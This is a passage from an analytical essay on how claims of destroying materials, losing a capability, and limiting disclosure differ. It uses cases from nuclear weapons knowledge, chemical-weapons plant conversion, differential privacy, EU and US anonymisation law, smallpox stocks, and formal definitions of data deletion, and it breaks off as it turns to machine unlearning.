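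They also recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but didn't test its copy until 1949, whereas Los Alamos had carried out its first test a little over two years after opening. This comparison is weaker than it looks, since the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors, which would have taken years even with perfect knowledge of the design.

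A more recent case supports the argument better. In the 2000s the United States wanted to refurbish an ageing warhead and needed a classified material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had lost the knowledge of how to make it, because the agency had kept few records of the process and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. The United States had never given up nuclear weapons and did not want to lose this capability. But the agency eventually made Fogbank again, after a delay and at extra cost, so it had lost only the ability to make the material quickly.

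The main objection is that a country can build a crude bomb with much less tacit knowledge than a modern warhead requires. The United States used its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. In about three person-years, they produced a design that the laboratory's experts apparently judged credible. They didn't have to build anything, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have cast the explosives or machined the core. But it does suggest that losing experienced designers would do less to prevent a first crude weapon than to prevent a compact missile warhead.

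Tacit knowledge can also become explicit, or unnecessary. Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its laboratories have recorded interviews with retired designers and built far more detailed simulations. Ordinary industry keeps improving its machine tools and computers, which may replace skills that a designer in 1950 had to learn by practice. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other things a weapons programme needs besides know-how, including fissile material, processing plants, computing power, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A country that loses its designers but keeps the rest may need only a few years to train new ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted much of this, and described uninvention as real but qualified. They claimed that T would grow, but left open by how much.

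### Irreversibility as the cost of reversal

In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to apply a principle of irreversibility to nuclear disarmament, but they didn't define irreversibility. Taken literally, it would mean that a state could never rearm, and nobody could certify that about a country that still had physicists and uranium.

Writers on disarmament have therefore tended to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. In a 2011 study for VERTIC, a London treaty-verification organisation, David Cliff, Hassan Elbahtimy and Andreas Persbo considered how difficult and costly each disarmament measure would be to undo. Storing a warhead's parts in separate buildings is cheap to reverse. Dismantling the warhead and mixing its uranium with ordinary uranium to make reactor fuel is much more expensive to reverse, because the state would have to enrich the uranium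 again. Closing the enrichment plant and letting its staff disperse raises the cost further. For AI models, the comparable quantity is the cost of the further training needed to restore an unlearned ability.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes a broader view of what a state would have to undo. He treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for, and describes irreversible disarmament as the "unmaking" of that system. This process erodes tacit knowledge, and might also erode the laboratories' budgets, the military units that train to use the weapons, and politicians' belief that a serious country needs them. A government that later wanted to rearm would have to persuade people as well as rebuild factories.

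The two approaches are compatible if political obstacles count toward the difficulty of reversal, but they require different evidence. An engineer can estimate the price of a new enrichment plant within some range. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how long a change in a country's beliefs about nuclear weapons will last, and a war could reverse it in weeks.

Another problem with measuring irreversibility by cost is that the same cost can deter one government but not another. A state at peace might not spend $10 billion on rearming, while one that expected an invasion might spend ten times as much. The cost also changes as technology does. A certificate can therefore state what reversal would probably cost at a given date, but deciding whether that cost is high enough requires judging how much the actor would be willing to pay.

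### The conversion test for chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, compares a converted weapons plant with other facilities, so it doesn't have to choose a cost or a number of years. States normally have to destroy the plants where they made chemical weapons, but Article V lets them ask to convert a plant to peaceful use in exceptional cases of compelling need. Under paragraph 14, the converted plant must be "not more capable of being reconverted into a chemical weapons production facility" than any other facility used for industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes that don't involve Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 1 lists the nerve agents, mustard gases and other chemicals that have little or no peaceful use.

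The test compares the converted plant with ordinary chemical plants and doesn't require zero capability. Engineers could adapt many ordinary plants to make a weapon, given enough time and money, so a standard of zero would rule out much of the chemical industry. Suppose they would need a year to adapt a typical fertiliser plant. A former nerve-agent plant that now makes fertiliser passes if converting it back would take at least a year, so it fails if engineers could do it in three months because the corrosion-resistant reactors and special ventilation are still there. The treaty's Verification Annex therefore requires the state to destroy all the plant's specialised equipment and remove the special features that distinguish its buildings from ordinary ones.

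This makes the claim much easier to check than a claim about T. Inspectors can search the plant for anything an ordinary plant wouldn't have, without having to work out how quickly a determined government could make sarin. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, member states declared 97 production facilities, destroyed 74 and converted 23.

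The wording leaves some room for argument because peaceful plants differ greatly, and a pesticide factory may be much closer to weapons production than a fertiliser factory. Read strictly, "any other facility" would mean that the converted plant must be no easier to reconvert than the peaceful plant least suited to making weapons, a standard few chemical plants could meet. Read loosely, it might allow a comparison with the most adaptable pesticide factory in the country. Looking for leftover specialised features avoids this problem in practice, but it is not quite the same test.

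Because the test is a comparison, it also sets no minimum difficulty for reconverting a plant. If new equipment made every chemical plant easier to adapt, a converted plant could become easier to reconvert and still pass. The test applies to the plant, but other countries worry about what the state can do. The chemists who ran the plant may still work there, and a state with twenty ordinary pesticide factories could use one of those instead. Passing the test therefore shows only that the old plant no longer gives the state a head start. To guard against later changes, the Verification Annex gives inspectors unimpeded access to a converted plant for ten years after certification, and the organisation's Executive Council then decides what further checks it needs.

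## Reducing information: the claim that released material reveals little

Hospitals regularly publish figures about their patients without destroying any records or losing any capability. They tell patients that a reader of the figures will learn little about any one patient, which is a disclosure claim. The US Census Bureau makes the same claim about households across the country. It publishes tables about small neighbourhoods and keeps each household's answers, which the National Archives opens to the public after 72 years.

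A disclosure claim compares what someone can infer with the released material and what the same person could infer without it. If F is the protected fact, K is what the observer already knows and R is the release, the claim is that

Pr[F, given K and R] ≈ Pr[F, given K].

Suppose a hospital's table shows that its only patient over 85 in March had HIV. A neighbour who knows that a particular 87-year-old was in the hospital that month may have thought her chance of having HIV was under 1%, but after reading the table is certain she has it. A stranger learns nothing about her, and neither does her doctor, who already knew. The hospital can't list everything that every possible reader knows, so it could easily certify a table that reveals a patient's diagnosis to one of them. Claims that released material reveals little have often been false. Researchers have identified people by name in supposedly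 anonymous hospital records and film ratings, and readers have copied text from under the black boxes in court filings.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It adds random noise to a release so that the release would have looked almost the same without any one person's data. Very little in the release can then have come from that person, and this holds regardless of what each reader already knows.

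A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs, and for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in whether they include one person's data. The number e is about 2.718. If ε (epsilon) is 0, the person's data makes no difference to the output. If ε is 1, any output is at most 2.718 times as likely with the person's data as without it, and the reverse also holds.

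A hospital can publish the number of its tuberculosis patients this way by adding a random number x to the true count, with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Suppose the true count is 41 with a certain patient and 40 without her. The density of publishing a number y is then proportional to e^(−ε|y−41|) if her record is in the data and to e^(−ε|y−40|) if it isn't. The distances from y to 41 and from y to 40 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, the noise changes the count by less than 3 about 95% of the time, which is tolerable for a count of 41 but too much for a count of 2.

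The definition limits how far the release can change anyone's mind. An observer who thinks it 10% likely that a person is in the data starts with odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. By Bayes' rule, the release multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability with the person to its probability without. With ε = 1, the ratio is at most 2.718, so the odds rise to at most 0.302, and

0.302 / (1 + 0.302) ≈ 23%.

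The observer's estimate can also fall, to about 4% at the lowest. It can rise to at most about 11% for ε = 0.1, 94% for ε = 5 and 99.96% for ε = 10. A company that advertises a mathematical proof of privacy with ε = 10 may be telling the truth, but the proof guarantees this person almost no privacy.

The ceiling holds however much computing power the observer has, but it assumes that one person's presence in the data is unconnected to anyone else's. If a family of five always uses the same hospital, the observer can look for traces of all five at once. The factor becomes e^5, and the ceiling rises from 23% to 94%. The definition also does not limit what a release reveals about people in general, such as a link between smoking and cancer that applies equally to smokers outside the data.

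Many practical procedures satisfy only a looser version, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. Two situations that meet this bound in both directions are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. A procedure that publishes each patient's full record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the looser version with ε = 0. At a hospital with 10,000 patients and δ = 1/10,000, that procedure would publish one full record on average. Practitioners therefore usually choose a δ far below one divided by the number of people.

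### Why the release can't show the guarantee

Suppose the hospital publishes the number 41. It may have added noise to the true count, or it may have published the true count itself. It may even publish 41 whatever the records contain, which would be perfectly private but useless. The reader sees the same number in each case. The guarantee applies to the procedure that produced the release, because the definition compares the probabilities of outputs, which can't be determined from a single output.

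Someone who certifies the claim therefore has to examine the procedure by reading the proof, checking that the software matches it, and confirming that nobody can recover the noise. If the hospital kept the noise value and an employee leaked it, anyone could subtract it and get the true count.

An auditor can also run the procedure thousands of times on each of two datasets that differ by one patient. If some output appears in 30% of runs with the patient and 5% of runs without, the probabilities differ by a factor of 6, so ε must be at least about 1.8 (ignoring sampling error and assuming δ = 0). That would refute a claim that ε is 1, but finding only smaller differences wouldn't confirm the claim, since the auditor might have missed the output or the pair of datasets that would have revealed a larger one.

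NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that its product will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy can't guarantee this for any positive value of its privacy parameter, ε. The buyer also needs to know what counts as one person's data. If the vendor's proof compares datasets that differ by a single hospital visit, the guarantee for a patient with 20 visits weakens to 20ε.

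### "Very small" risk under HIPAA

Most organisations that share medical data don't use differential privacy. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of removing identities as legal rather than technical, because the law regulates data that identifies a person. In the United States, the main law for medical records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Under its privacy rule, hospitals can free data from the rule's restrictions in two ways. One is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and most dates, provided the hospital doesn't know that what remains could identify someone.

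The other method is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that an anticipated recipient would have only a "very small" risk of identifying a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. The US Department of Health and Human Services has declined to set a number for "very small", because the risk depends on the data and on who will receive it.

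An expert might start by counting how many people share a combination of details. The department's guidance cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode together are unique for more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the postcode are unique for about 0.04%. Releasing the second set instead of the first therefore removes most of the risk that these details will identify someone. But the expert still has to judge which other details a recipient could look up, and whether the recipient is likely to try. Competent experts could disagree, and the rule doesn't require the expert to be independent of the hospital.

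A low risk of identification also doesn't establish that a file reveals little about the people in it. If a file includes 40 men in their fifties from one district, and all 40 have hepatitis, an observer who knows that a certain man is among them learns his diagnosis without being able to tell which record is his. An expert who considered only whether someone could match a name to a record might approve this file.

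### Means reasonably likely to be used

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, organisations have to consider all the means that they or another person are reasonably likely to use to identify that person. The Council of the EU (2026) restated this test in a compromise text in February 2026. The relevant factors include cost, time, and available technology. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a method isn't reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or would take disproportionate effort. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, has also applied the test to AI models.

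Under the EU test, a person can become identifiable because a search became cheaper, even though the data and everything else in circulation stayed the same. Under differential privacy, cheaper computing doesn't change the bound. The EU test is still useful for the many files that organisations already hold and can't replace with noisy statistics, such as letters and case notes. For these, someone has to judge what a realistic attacker could do.

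In July 2026, the EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, under which the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the final version would replace an opinion from 2014. The consultation on the draft closed on October 30.

Genetic data is a hard case for this approach. A research institute might share patients' DNA sequences with a university and forbid it to pass them on to patients' relatives. Chatzitheodorou points out in *It's all 'relative'* that the relatives' own genetic information could still be used to identify the patients. If a patient's cousin had put a DNA profile on a public genealogy site, someone at the university might be able to use it to find the patient.

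### EDPS v SRB

A Court of Justice ruling from September 2025, *EDPS v SRB*, supports the idea that anonymity depends on who holds the data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency for failing banks. After it dealt with the collapse of Banco Popular Español in 2017, it invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. It had first replaced the names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to people (datenschutz notizen, *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*). Lawyers call such data pseudonymised.

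Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, reasoning that the EDPS should have examined whether Deloitte could identify the commenters.

According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, the Court of Justice held that whether pseudonymised data is personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The Court rejected the EDPS's position that such data is personal for everyone. The same comments could therefore be personal data for the SRB, which had the codes, but not for Deloitte. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as endorsing this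 relative approach.

The SRB still lost the appeal. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court also held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. It held that the duty to inform people of who will receive their data must be assessed from the viewpoint of the organisation that collects it, at the time of collection. Since the SRB could identify the authors, it couldn't avoid this duty by arguing that Deloitte couldn't identify them.

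After this ruling, a certificate stating that a file "is anonymous" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom. Deloitte might truthfully have certified its copy as anonymous when the SRB could not have certified an identical copy, because the two organisations had access to different codes and other information. Deloitte's statement could also become false later if it hired a former SRB employee who had kept the codes.

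### The proposed change to the EU definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

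The proposal resembles the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, but its treatment of later recipients worried critics. A company could classify a file as non-personal and sell it to a buyer who could identify everyone in it. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the EDPB and the EDPS argued in a joint opinion that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to letting the Commission decide the status of pseudonymised data, because doing so would directly affect which data the law covers.

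On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position that drops the new definition and keeps the existing one (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The position also adds rules on pseudonymisation, so the dispute may return in another form. Under the draft of October 2, pseudonymised data could still count as non-personal for certain recipients, with added safeguards (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

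The European Parliament had not settled its own position by early December 2026. The two members leading the work, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, had more than 1,500 amendments to consider. Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Salla argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. The privacy group noyb graded over 1,000 of the amendments for its *Ranking* and found that some would still narrow the scope of privacy protection. The Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. Until the two institutions adopt a change, the existing definition and the Court's interpretation of it apply.

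### Why the claim weakens over time

A release can become more revealing without changing. Suppose a published hospital record could belong to any of 40 people in a district, judging by age, sex and month of admission. An observer looking for a particular man among the 40 gives him a 1 in 40 chance of being the patient. A year later someone leaks a pharmacy's customer list, and only four of the 40, including him, bought the drug named in the record. His chance rises to 1 in 4. If a social media post then rules out the other three, the observer knows the record is his.

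The expert who approved the release may have been right about what information was reasonably available that day, but more may have become available since. Some experts therefore put an expiry date on HIPAA determinations, although the rule doesn't require one. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) similarly recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically, since AI and re-identification techniques keep improving.

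The EDPB raised similar concerns about search data. The Commission plans to specify how Alphabet, Google's parent company, must share anonymised search data with rival search engines. In a letter to the Commission, EDPB chair Anu Talus (2026) stressed that the proposed measures might not achieve anonymity in other circumstances and that the Commission should closely monitor how they work in practice. Talus also pointed out that the anonymisation covers only the person who typed the search. If a user searched for a neighbour's name and the word "bankruptcy", removing the user's identity would not protect the neighbour.

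New outside data doesn't weaken a differential privacy guarantee in this way. The leaked pharmacy list may raise the observer's starting estimate, but the noisy release still multiplies the odds by at most e^ε. Further releases about the same people do weaken it, because each one can multiply the odds again. Two releases with ε₁ and ε₂ together have a guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂. A hospital that publishes one figure with ε = 0.1 limits the observer's estimate in the earlier example to 11%. If it publishes one every week for a year, the total ε is 5.2 and the limit rises to 95%. Tighter formulas exist for long series of releases, but the total still grows.

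Repeated releases can undo the noise. If the hospital published the same tuberculosis count 100 times, with fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, the average would almost always round to the true count. Without noise, just two exact counts can reveal a patient's diagnosis. If the hospital published a count of 41 on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, anyone who knew that it had admitted only one patient in between, and discharged nobody, would know that the new patient had tuberculosis.

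Organisations that use differential privacy can set a maximum total for ε, called a privacy budget, and stop publishing when they reach it. HIPAA and the GDPR provide no comparable rule for adding up risks. Two experts might each correctly judge that the risk from a file is very small and approve it, without knowing that the other has approved a different file about the same patients. A privacy budget also covers only the releases counted towards it. If two hospitals treat the same patients and each keeps to a total of ε = 1, a patient of both is guaranteed only a total of ε = 2, which is weaker protection. Certifying that patient's total would require a list of every release, by any organisation, that used the patient's data.

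## Why none of the three claims implies another

A hospital that publishes a noisy count of its tuberculosis patients reveals little about any of them, but it still has all their records. Its disclosure claim is true, but a claim that it had destroyed the records would be false, so a true disclosure claim doesn't guarantee a true destruction claim. Someone who receives a certificate for one of the three claims might infer either of the other two, but each of the six possible inferences fails in at least one case.

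Governments have argued for more than four decades about whether to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus. Part of the argument is about whether destroying all of a dangerous thing means that nobody can use it, which is probably the most tempting inference to make.

### The last stocks of smallpox virus

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but some laboratories still had samples of variola, the virus that causes it. Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011) notes that a survey of these holdings was voluntary, so it couldn't rule out stocks that laboratories had hidden or forgotten.

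In 1984 the World Health Assembly authorised only two government laboratories to keep the smallpox virus. The two repositories today are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Koltsovo, Siberia. WHO inspects both every two years. At its latest inspection in Atlanta, in April and May 2026, WHO found nothing that needed immediate correction.

In 1990 a WHO committee recommended destroying the smallpox virus stocks by the end of 1993, after scientists had sequenced the DNA of representative strains. The World Health Assembly later set a date of June 1999 but has postponed destruction ever since. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) records the decision to allow "further, temporary, retention" for research. In 2011 the United States and Russia wanted to wait five years before setting a new date, while Iran led the countries calling for immediate destruction.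 The Assembly put off the decision for three years, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks* (2011). In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus, and it plans to review the matter by 2029, according to WHO's page on its *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research*.

Those who favour destruction argue mainly that variola, the smallpox virus, could escape or be obtained by people who would misuse it. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reports that in September 1994 all ten members of a WHO committee agreed that the possible harm from an accidental outbreak or biological warfare outweighed the value of research on the virus. Supporters of destruction add that scientists can do much of the research with the published genome, and that manufacturers can make vaccine without variola. Asher cites a 2010 review for WHO that found the stocks served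 no essential public health purpose. At a WHO meeting in January 2024, Thailand repeated its call for destruction and said that, in the meantime, the countries that want to keep the virus should pay for cheap vaccines and medicines for developing countries.

Those who want to keep the virus reply that an outbreak could start from a stock nobody knows about, in a population with almost no immunity. By 2015, about 3.6 billion people were too young to have been routinely vaccinated. The United States told the same 2024 meeting that the stocks should be destroyed only when the world is ready for an outbreak and no longer needs them to develop treatments, according to WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024).

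The research argument is stronger for some products than for others. US regulators approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in July 2018. Two months later, most members of WHO's advisory committee thought scientists still needed live virus to develop more drugs, especially one that works differently from tecovirimat. Most thought safer vaccines didn't require live virus beyond the studies already approved, and the committee was divided about diagnostic tests, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).

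The worry about unknown stocks is realistic. In June 2014, staff at a US laboratory found 16 old vials that were labelled as variola or looked as if they might contain it. Six did, and the virus in all six was still viable. Scientists sequenced the samples, one of which was a previously unknown strain, and then destroyed them in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. This is excellent evidence that those six vials were destroyed, but it isn't evidence about vials in other freezers, and the scientists kept the sequences.

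### The synthesis of horsepox

Even a complete inventory of variola wouldn't settle the capability claim, because scientists can now build some viruses from their published genomes. The most relevant case is horsepox, a close relative of variola that doesn't infect humans and that scientists believe is extinct in nature. Tonix Pharmaceuticals wanted it as a possible basis for a safer smallpox vaccine. The US Department of Agriculture had once held a sample but told Tonix it no longer did, according to Michigan Public (2018).

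Tonix then funded a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta to construct the virus from synthetic DNA. WHO's advisory committee heard about the result in 2016. Tonix announced it in March 2017, according to *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017), and the team published it in January 2018. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* put the cost at about $100,000 plus labour. The Department of Agriculture's sample was gone, as the department had said, but Tonix still obtained the virus.

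The work drew strong criticism. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argued that publishing it had lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox, and that the expected benefits didn't justify this. In *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*, Imperiale (2018) introduced a commentary by the biosecurity researcher Gregory Koblentz, who thought the scientific and commercial reasons for the project were weak. Seth Lederman of Tonix told Michigan Public that success had seemed so unlikely that the team may have spent less time on the implications than people would expect. He added that they had followed all the Canadian regulations.

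Nobody is publicly known to have built variola, but WHO's advisers concluded in 2015, before the horsepox result, that it could be done. More than 45 variola genomes were public by then. The advisers thought that building the virus would take a deliberate and sustained effort, but that because it was possible, destroying the stocks would be "not irrevocable" (*The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology*, 2015). WHO's recommendations prohibit attempts to make the virus and bar all other laboratories from holding more than 20% of its genome. A group that wanted a weapon would presumably ignore them.

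If both repositories destroyed their stocks tomorrow, the claim that every known sample was gone would be true, but the claim that a well-equipped team of virologists couldn't produce the virus within, say, two years would still be doubtful. Destruction could matter for less skilled actors, since someone who could steal a vial may be unable to build a virus.

Because someone could synthesize the virus, destroying the stocks would remove less of the danger than supporters of destruction once hoped. It would also hinder research less than opponents feared, since governments could in principle allow researchers to rebuild the virus if they needed it.

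Variola also shows that people can lack a capability even when the relevant information is public. Scientists published complete variola genomes in the 1990s. A university laboratory that had given up its samples could then read the sequence but had no practical way to turn it into a virus. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, researchers had considered it infeasible to synthesize such large viruses. The laboratory could therefore have truthfully claimed that it lacked the capability to make the virus, but not that published material revealed little about the genome.

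### Deletion as if the person had never taken part

Cryptographers have tried to define deletion precisely enough to prove that a computer system achieves it. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) start from the idea that deletion should leave no trace. They compare a real world, in which Alice gives a company her data and later asks it to delete it, with an ideal world, in which she never contacts the company. The company's memory after the deletion and everything other people have seen of its behaviour must look nearly the same in both worlds.

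Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, call this deletion-as-confidentiality. If V is what other people have seen and s is the state of the company's memory, their version of the condition is that

(V, s) in the real world ≈ (V, s) in the ideal world,

where ≈ stands for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, the same bound on probabilities that differential privacy uses.

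A company can erase Alice's file and still leave information about it behind. If it stores its customers' files side by side, the gap may reveal how large hers was, or at least that a file used to be there. Garg and colleagues assume that the company is honest and wants to know whether its system works. They don't try to give it a way to convince Alice that her file is gone, because a dishonest company could always have made a secret copy.

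The condition on V means the company can never show Alice's data to anyone, even before she asks for deletion. A private file-storage service can meet this condition, but a public bulletin board can't, because once Bob has read Alice's post, he has seen something he wouldn't have seen if she had never taken part.

In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne (2022) therefore proposed a weaker definition that separates deletion from privacy. Roughly, the company may keep information about Alice only if other people have already seen it. Cohen and colleagues consider this too weak. A bulletin board that recorded who had read each post could comply while keeping every one of Alice's posts that anyone had read.

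### Deletion as control over later use

Cohen and colleagues propose deletion-as-control instead. After Alice's request, the company's memory and future behaviour must not depend on her data, except through the effect her data has already had on other people. The bulletin board can satisfy this by deleting her posts, provided its storage layout doesn't reveal past insertions and deletions. If Bob has copied one of her posts and published it under his own name, his copy can stay.

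The deletion succeeds even if everyone has read Alice's post. The board no longer has the post, so the claim that its copies were destroyed is true. But the readers still know what Alice wrote, even if none of them saved a copy, so a claim that the board's releases revealed little about her would be false.

The formal test asks whether the company's memory has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve Alice. Let R be the random choices the company's software made. We rerun the software with only the messages that other people actually sent, and with different random choices R′. The company passes if there is a way of choosing R′ such that

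1. the rerun ends with the same memory as the real run, with probability at least 1 − δ, and
2. R′ and R are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a program starts from a secret random digit, adds every number that people send, and keeps only the last digit of the total. If it starts from 3, Alice sends 5 and Bob sends 4, the total is 12 and the program stores 2. Alice then asks for deletion, and the program does nothing. Without Alice's number, a starting digit of 8 would also have led to 2, because 8 + 4 = 12. The program was as likely to start from 8 as from 3, and it didn't keep the starting digit, so the stored 2 contains no information about what Alice sent. The program therefore passes with ε and δ both equal to 0.

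A company can also meet a deletion request for a trained model by doing nothing. It collects people's data, trains the model with differential privacy, erases the data and publishes the model. The company would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without Alice's data, and the training's ε and δ carry over to the deletion guarantee. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers reject any definition under which a company can claim to have unlearned something without acting. They reply that if a person had almost no influence on the result, there is almost nothing to remove.

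This model can reveal very little about any one patient and still be good at diagnosis. Its disclosure claim would then be true, but a claim that the company has lost the ability to diagnose would be false, even if every patient in the training data asked for deletion, because the published model would work as well as before. Like any differential privacy guarantee, this one protects individuals and may give a large group almost no protection.

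### The theorem connecting the two definitions

Cohen and colleagues prove that deletion-as-confidentiality implies deletion-as-control, with the same ε and δ, if Alice sends messages only to the company and asks for deletion only when someone else tells her to. In the proof, confidentiality already makes the company's memory, together with what others have seen, almost as likely without Alice as with her. So for nearly every memory state the company reaches with her, some random choices would have produced the same state without her.

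The theorem can fail without these conditions. One counterexample is a company that ignores Alice's deletion request if another customer has sent it her private account number. If she tells nobody the number, the company deletes her data properly and satisfies confidentiality. But if she gives the number to Bob and he sends it in, the company keeps her data and fails the test for control.

The condition on timing rules out a different trick. When Alice signs up, the company gives her a random number between 1 and a million. If she asks for deletion when the company has exactly that many customers, it doesn't remove her data straight away. Someone who doesn't know the number would almost never tell her to ask at that moment, but Alice knows it and could wait.

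The reverse implication fails because the bulletin board satisfies control but not confidentiality. The theorem also does not mean that a disclosure claim implies a destruction claim, because deletion-as-confidentiality covers the company's memory as well as what others see. A storage service that never showed Alice's files to anyone but ignored her deletion request would meet the requirement about what others see but not the one about its own memory.

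### Whether all three claims are about information

Someone could object that all three claims are about who has what information. A file is information, a skill is information in a person's head, and a disclosure claim is about information by definition. A complete account of who has what would then settle all three.

Such an account wouldn't settle whether a capability has been lost. WHO's advisers attributed the growing risk of someone re-creating variola to the availability of genetic material, suitable machines and know-how, all of which are separate from the published sequence. DNA suppliers can screen orders and refuse suspicious ones. A customer who is refused can still read the genome but lacks the material to make the virus.

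Skill can disappear while documents and finished products remain. In the years when the United States lacked the tacit knowledge to make the warhead material Fogbank, it still had old warheads containing the material. The capability claim that it could not make Fogbank within a year would have been true, but a claim that no Fogbank remained would have been false.

Computing power also limits what someone can do with information. If a hospital gave all its records and a complete training program to a large software company and to a clinic with one old laptop, both would have the same information, but the clinic couldn't train a model with 8 billion weights in a year. Encryption relies on a similar limit. An encrypted file usually contains enough information to determine the original, but nobody has the computing power to try every key.

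A defender of the objection could define information broadly enough to include machines, materials and computing time. That would make the objection true by definition, but it wouldn't help anyone check a certificate. An assessor would still have to look for copies on servers, find out what staff and equipment the company has, and work out what a reader could infer from a release.

### Destruction as a means to another end

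People often order the destruction of copies because they want to remove a capability or limit what others can learn. Supporters of destroying the smallpox stocks want to prevent an outbreak, and a patient who asks a hospital to erase a file usually wants nobody to read it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with the photo app Everalbum that Cohen and colleagues describe as "algorithmic disgorgement", a measure meant to leave a company with no benefit from data it collected improperly. They argue that differential privacy shouldn't exempt a company from disgorgement, since a model that reveals almost nothing about any one person can still be valuable. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, by contrast, the clause lets the company keep scans of the same books, so destroying the pirated files seems to be an end in itself.

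Destroying items removes a capability if the actor needs them for the task and can't replace them within the period that matters. A random encryption key meets both conditions. Variola probably met them in 1980, but it is much less clear that it does now. Destruction keeps a fact private if nobody has already learned it from the items and no other source reveals it. Evidence that someone shredded a file or incinerated a vial doesn't show that any of these conditions holds, and in the cases below the inference from one claim to another fails.

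| True claim | False claim | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Capability | Both repositories destroy their variola, but a skilled team could probably rebuild it |
| Destruction | Disclosure | A bulletin board deletes a post that everyone has read |
| Capability | Destruction | The United States can't make new Fogbank for some years but still has warheads containing it |
| Capability | Disclosure | A 1990s laboratory without samples can't make variola, but anyone can read the genome |
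| Disclosure | Destruction | A hospital publishes a noisy count and keeps the records |
| Disclosure | Capability | A privately trained model reveals little about any patient but still diagnoses well |

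## What machine unlearning claims actually assert

If the software company tells the hospital that it has "unlearned" the inpatient records, the hospital can't tell which of the three claims the company is making, because companies and researchers use the word to mean at least five different things.

| Statement | Certification target | A fact that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
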